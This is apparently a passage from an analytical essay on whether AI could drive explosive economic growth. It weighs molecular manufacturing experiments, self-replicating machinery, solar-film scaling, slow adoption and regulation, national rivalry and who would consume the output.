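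Shrinking machines more modestly would also help. An engineer who commented on Binder's work estimated that a machine shop at a fifth of the usual size could copy itself in about five weeks. But its parts would need tolerances five times as fine, and ovens and electric motors gain little from being smaller.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit around a single atom and that the atom would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men argue about this.

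Drexler replied that his machines have no such fingers and instead move whole molecules, whose bonds hold their atoms in place. He compared this to what enzymes do in cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that life has never made a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. Drexler said his factories would use machines, not enzymes. The machines would bring molecules together without a liquid and prevent most unwanted reactions by holding the molecules in position. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction, and that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

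### Eighteen carbon atoms

Experiments have since answered part of Smalley's objection. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a surface. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reverses this arrangement, so that molecules standing on the surface act as tips and work on a flat silicon chip above them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how such a molecule pulls a hydrogen atom off the chip. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) reports adding carbon to the chip.

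Each tool molecule carries two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site, strip off the iodine and line up the molecule with the site. Then they bring the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step, until the carbon moves to the chip. The whole process takes place at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

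Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. The chance of completing the pattern without a mistake is the product of these rates, about 70 percent. Their largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the same programme, also reports removing silicon atoms.

Smalley was therefore wrong that such precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid. He may still be right that the list of useful reactions is short, since this work covers only a few reactions, on one kind of surface and in extreme cold. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article sympathetic to the programme, says the experiments don't amount to a molecular assembler. Every transfer also uses up a tool molecule that chemists made by ordinary methods.

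Building much larger objects would require a far lower error rate. If each step succeeds 97 percent of the time, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is less than one in a trillion. An even chance would require an error rate below 0.07 percent per step, unless the machine could find and repair its mistakes.

Building things atom by atom would also take an enormous number of machines. A gram of carbon contains $5 \times 10^{22}$ atoms. Drexler expected a device to perform a million reactions per second. At two atoms per reaction, one device would take 800 million years to place them all. Building a gram a day would take about 290 billion devices, which is only practical if devices can build more devices. Starting from one device, reaching that number would take 38 doublings. Even if each doubling took a day, that would be less than six weeks, so nearly all the delay would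 come before the first self-copying device existed.

That wait has already been long. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, one of CBN's principal scientists joined its predecessor in 2008, 18 years before these results. More intelligence could have shortened the theoretical work, but someone would still have had to build the microscopes and make the molecules.

### Algae, flies and rats

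Living things show that complicated machinery can copy itself quickly. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours. Forethought uses animals to estimate the top speed of its third stage of industrial growth, in which tiny machines build almost anything that physics allows. Fruit flies become adults in a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so their numbers can double in about a day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks to double. Forethought concludes that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Two of its researchers discuss the case for weekly doubling in a January 2026 podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

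Algae are better evidence than flies, because they need only light, water, carbon dioxide and minerals, while flies eat food that other organisms have made. But a cell makes only its own parts, while an industrial economy also has to make steel, motors and chips, and the furnaces and tools that produce them. Algae can't generate electricity, build large rigid structures or send energy over long distances. Forethought imagines machines that first multiply like organisms and then switch to building complex equipment when an AI tells them to, but it admits that nobody has a language for giving a fruit fly such instructions.

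Forethought also estimates the top speed from learning curves. It expects the growth rate of the robot population to double after every one to five doublings of the population. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and all the later ones together take another 18 months. Forethought extends the calculation to 100 trillion humanoid robots, which would use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. By then the number of robots would double in a few hours, or in less than a second on the most favourable learning curve. The last figure is absurd, so the curves can't be extended that far. The early part of the calculation is more believable. Half of the total time goes into the first three doublings, when robots are still much like today's.

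Growth this fast also could not last long. Covering all of the Earth's land with Binder's panels would supply about 330 times as much power as the world uses now. Power use that doubled every month would reach that level in a little over eight months. Nuclear power needs less land but adds heat. A million gigawatts of it, about 55 times today's energy use, would add 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

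### How small the first step could be

All these technologies would speed up building once they existed, but people or AIs would first have to develop them through experiments and production using today's slower equipment. The length of this delay depends largely on how small the first working system can be.

The first system built with Binder's solar film could be quite small. To supply a millionth of the world's energy, it would deliver 18 megawatts from roughly half a square kilometre of film weighing about 50 tonnes. One of his aluminium cells could make enough metal in a year for the power lines of about 15 such systems. At one doubling a month, the film would supply as much energy as the whole world uses today after 20 months. In Binder's model, existing methods take four to five years to double the electricity supply for the first time. The film would therefore reach today's world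 energy use before that first doubling if the initial system was working within about two and a half years and its builders could buy all the robots and chips they needed.

Testing might not take long either. In an economy that doubles every 16 days, only about 2 percent of the equipment is more than three months old, so a three-month trial would reveal most of the failures that matter during such fast growth. An AI could also test thousands of films at once.

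Molecular manufacturing could start from an even smaller amount of material but would probably need more steps. In 2003 Drexler suggested making simple machines in a liquid from molecules that assemble themselves, then using those machines to build more precise ones. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI's success in designing proteins has opened a path to such machinery. Bacteria can already produce many designed proteins cheaply, so the first machines might not need a new factory. But each generation of machines has to work before it can build the next. Ten generations that each took six months to build and debug would take five years, however quickly an AI could design them.

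Design could advance faster than construction if an AI's predictions were good enough to skip most of those generations, and if existing equipment could make the first system that copies itself. It would also have to make most of its own parts, or it would soon depend on industries that grow more slowly. Solar film comes closer to meeting these conditions than molecular manufacturing, but it still relies on ordinary industry for robots and chips. New technology is therefore more likely to speed up the later doublings of the economy than the first.

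## Demand, law and adoption

People also have to permit and use new machines, and they often don't, even when the benefits would be large. The economist Tyler Cowen gave the example of clean water in a 2024 conference interview, which Patel published as *Tyler Cowen*. Most of sub-Saharan Africa still has no reliable supply, although engineers have known how to provide one for over a century. "The intelligence required for that is not scarce," Cowen said. He expects countries to have similar trouble taking advantage of strong AI.

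Erdil and Besiroglu agreed when Patel put this to them. Besiroglu took it as an objection to the idea of geniuses in a data centre, who could design any number of water systems without any being built. Their own forecast assumes that workers, machines and skills all multiply together, so it doesn't depend on intelligence being the scarce input.

Their reply is only partly convincing. Full automation would make pumps and treatment plants much cheaper and supply technicians to repair them. But labour is already cheap in most of the region, and many wells stay broken because nobody has organised or paid for repairs. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves doubt that anyone could simply bring better management to these countries. If governments and utilities that work badly now are also slow to adopt AI, the countries that need it most may be the last to get it. The water example is good evidence that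 AI will spread unevenly, but much weaker evidence about how fast the fastest-growing country could grow, since many other countries had the same knowledge and did build the pipes.

### Half a percentage point

Cowen thinks AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. In another interview, Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, he said this would raise American growth from about 2 to 2.5 percent, enough to fix the country's budget deficit problems. His main reason is that government, health care, education and non-profits make up roughly half of the American economy and will use AI badly. He guesses that better users of AI would take 30 years to replace them.

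The earlier CES table allows a rough check of Cowen's figure. Making half of the economy infinitely productive would double output with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and raise it by 19 percent with $\sigma$ at 0.2. Spread over 30 years, those gains would add 2.3 and 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, respectively. Cowen's figure therefore requires either that the two halves be very strong complements or that progress also be slow in the half that AI improves.

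Binder's slow half also consists mostly of things people consume. Machinery, construction and basic metals make up 44 percent of his fastest-growing economy but less than 7 percent of today's, and they can all grow without hospitals or universities adopting AI first. Slow adoption in hospitals would hold back living standards more than it would hold back industrial growth. Government is the exception, because officials decide who may build a factory or a power line.

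Cowen says he trusts AI experts on AI, and trusts people who study how technologies spread on how quickly AI will spread. The second group never expects a rapid take-off. Deferring to each group on its own subject is sensible, but the second group has studied tools that people had to learn to use, and has had no chance to study a machine that could do the learning itself.

Cowen also expects that once AI visibly changes the world, people who prepared their children for a different one will oppose it. He does not predict whether they will succeed.

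### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, however quickly the models improve, because adoption is slow. After a company releases a better model, other companies have to build products with it, people have to change how they work, and firms and laws may have to change too.

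In their main historical example, electricity had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. At first, factory owners simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, which saved them little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

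Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. There are good reasons for caution. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

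Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, in part because companies couldn't put many on the road before they were safe. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take more than 11 years to drive that far, while 10,000 cars would take about six weeks. But regulators are reluctant to allow 10,000 cars before they have evidence of safety. Data on minor crashes provide some of that evidence sooner, and a superintelligence could build better simulators, though officials would still have to decide whether to trust them.

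Erdil thinks AI workers would spread faster than electricity did, because companies already know how to take on staff. Even in a difficult job, a new employee needs perhaps six months to become productive. In his view, today's AI spreads slowly because firms have to reorganise around it, whereas an AI that could replace a worker would fit into the existing organisation. This is a strong reply to the comparison with electric motors, but it is weaker where the law requires a licensed person to take responsibility, as in medicine.

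The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only real disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, and do it better. If AI lacks a skill, companies can pay people to record themselves using that skill and train the next model on the recordings. That may settle whether the economy will eventually need human workers, but not how long the change will take, because an AI could be capable of running a hospital years before anyone let it.

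Narayanan and Kapoor have since become a little more open about what could prove them wrong. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that AI can't remove outside limits by improving its own design, and admits only in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In a keynote the next summer, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said openly that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. He still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study such bottlenecks and repeated that human and organisational change will set the pace.

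Their historical evidence is strong for AI that people use as a tool, but it applies less directly to superintelligence. They consider that concept incoherent as people usually describe it, and they say they don't know what will come after the advanced but limited AI they have in mind.

### Adoption in 2026

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, and that share had not risen.

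Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the measure used. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The survey behind those figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which treats an hour of work with AI as about 25 percent more productive than one without. At that rate, even using AI for every working hour would raise productivity by only a quarter. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a similar gap between access and use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT users could first choose models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent did so on any given day.

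These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there can be a large gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. Binder reported in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, yet about three quarters of American businesses weren't using AI. A talk to historians, How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), describes the way people are taking up AI as entirely ordinary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) notes that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the case for slow economic effects, because growth has been average and American unemployment is below 5 percent.

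But the surveys measure how quickly people take up an assistant that needs supervision. A shop owner with no use for a chatbot might pay a few dollars a day for an AI that could manage the shop competently. If AI could do whole jobs, entrepreneurs could also build new firms around it and take customers from firms that had never adopted it. The survey figures neither show that this would happen quickly nor rule it out.

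Surveys of businesses also count users, but an industrial build-up depends on money. Five technology companies plan investment equal to about 2.5 percent of American output, yet they would barely affect the results of such a survey.

### A few industries or the whole economy

Slow adoption matters more if AI has to spread widely before growth speeds up. Erdil and Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work, not from research. The United States spends about 3.5 percent of its output on research and development, while pay for all kinds of work accounts for about 60 percent.

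Spending on research understates its value, because a good idea also benefits companies that didn't pay for it. Even so, the earlier estimates support Erdil and Barnett, since a tenfold rise in research effort would eventually raise productivity only about twofold, while a tenfold rise in both workers and capital would multiply output by ten.

Patel's robot city would avoid most of the obstacles to adoption. It would need permission to build in one place, but no hospital, school or law firm would have to change. Erdil thinks people favour such narrow scenarios partly because they overestimate how hard it would be to get AI accepted everywhere. He thinks they generalise from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, which governments could restrict at a modest cost compared with that of giving up AI workers.

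AI may also need wide use to improve. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that research and everyday use feed into each other. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Erdil expects companies to keep collecting data this way. A superintelligence that already knew how to do most jobs would gain less from such data.

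The effects would also depend on how widely AI is deployed. Automating steelworks, construction and power stations could make industry grow very fast while nurses and teachers worked much as before. People would first notice the growth in the landscape and the price of manufactured goods. AI would improve most of what they spend money on only if it also reached the services that Cowen expects to adopt it slowly.

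### One permissive country

Erdil considers regulation the strongest objection to explosive growth. He expects growth to differ mainly between legal jurisdictions, as in the Industrial Revolution, when Britain and the Netherlands pulled ahead and other countries caught up later. On this view, explosive growth could still happen if most governments restricted AI, as long as one did not.

How soon this would matter to the world depends on the size of that country. Suppose its output grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. If it starts with a share $s$ of world output, it produces as much as all other countries together after

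$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1.30}{1.03}\right)} \text{ years}$$

| Share of world output at the start | Years until it matches all other countries |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percent (about the United Arab Emirates) | 23 |
| 5 percent | 13 |
| 25 percent (about the United States) | 5 |

A small country would probably run out of land or suppliers long before the 23 years were over. Other countries could also easily stop its growth. When Patel asked about an American embargo on the Emirates, Besiroglu said that whatever provoked the embargo would also tempt other countries to copy the policies behind the growth. That is plausible, but a country that imports all its advanced chips could lose its supply years before anyone copied its policies. A large country could grow even under an embargo, according to Erdil, though it would first have to build its own versions of the foreign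 industries it had relied on. The argument from one permissive country is therefore convincing for the United States or China but doubtful for a small state.

Rivalry makes it harder for large countries to agree to restrain AI. Governments have jointly restrained human cloning, but Erdil points out that cloning is less valuable than AI and matters less for national security. He still wouldn't call it unreasonable to put a 10 to 20 percent chance on worldwide rules slowing AI enough to prevent explosive growth.

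Voters might demand such rules, though Besiroglu expects many to support automation because their homes or pension savings would gain enormously in value. But the richest tenth of American households own well over 80% of the shares that households hold, so a typical worker might lose more in wages than they gained from investments.

In their podcast, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss whether an authoritarian government could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial build-up. Such a government can override local objections and force a high rate of investment. Democracies have also done this when they felt threatened, as the United States did in the 1940s.

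Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that producing twice as much as a rival could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Output takes 30 years to double at 2.3 percent growth, but a country that doubled its output by building more of the same factories would have twice as many weapons, not more advanced ones. Erdil doubts that even a real one-year lead in technology would make war attractive, because old nuclear missiles may still deter an attack. He thinks China's 1990 arsenal might be enough today.

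### Who would buy the output

Patel asked who would consume everything produced if the economy became 100 times as large within about a decade. Besiroglu answered that world output per person averages about $10,000 a year, while some people enjoy millions and don't seem tired of it. A hundredfold increase would bring the average to $1 million. Erdil conceded that people might not want quite 100 times as much of what they buy today.

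Both expect most of the growth to come from new kinds of products. After the Industrial Revolution, people travelled by train and later took antibiotics, as well as eating more grain and building more farmhouses. Some consumption is limited by the time it takes. When Patel said he would make many more podcasts once he had advanced AI, Cowen promised to listen but warned that he would be "bottlenecked by time". Better medicines and larger homes avoid this limit because they take no extra time to use.

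Consumers would matter less in the early years, because industrial firms would sell mainly to each other. A steelworks would sell to machine makers, who would sell machines to mines and other steelworks. The new machines count as output even if no household buys one. Investors would still have to believe that people would eventually want what the machines could make. Consumption could rise quickly in the meantime. If output grew 14-fold in ten years and the share that people consumed fell by half, they would still consume seven times as much.

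Most people might not be able to afford what the economy produced. Erdil and Besiroglu expect wages to rise at first, while AI does only part of people's work, and to fall once AI workers can compete for every job. The income from production would then go mainly to the owners of capital. Total income would still be enough to buy everything the economy made, but the economy would make what the owners wanted unless governments taxed and redistributed some of the owners' income. This wouldn't necessarily slow growth, because rich owners tend to reinvest more of their income.

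Governments might be the hardest buyers to satisfy. A household eventually has enough cars, but how many drones an army wants depends on how many its rival has. But weapons don't produce anything, so spending on them instead of reinvesting slows growth. In Binder's emergency-running case, the economy grows by 32 percent a year if it reinvests 54 percent of its output after replacing what wears out. If an arms race took 40 of those 54 percentage points, growth would fall to about 8 percent.
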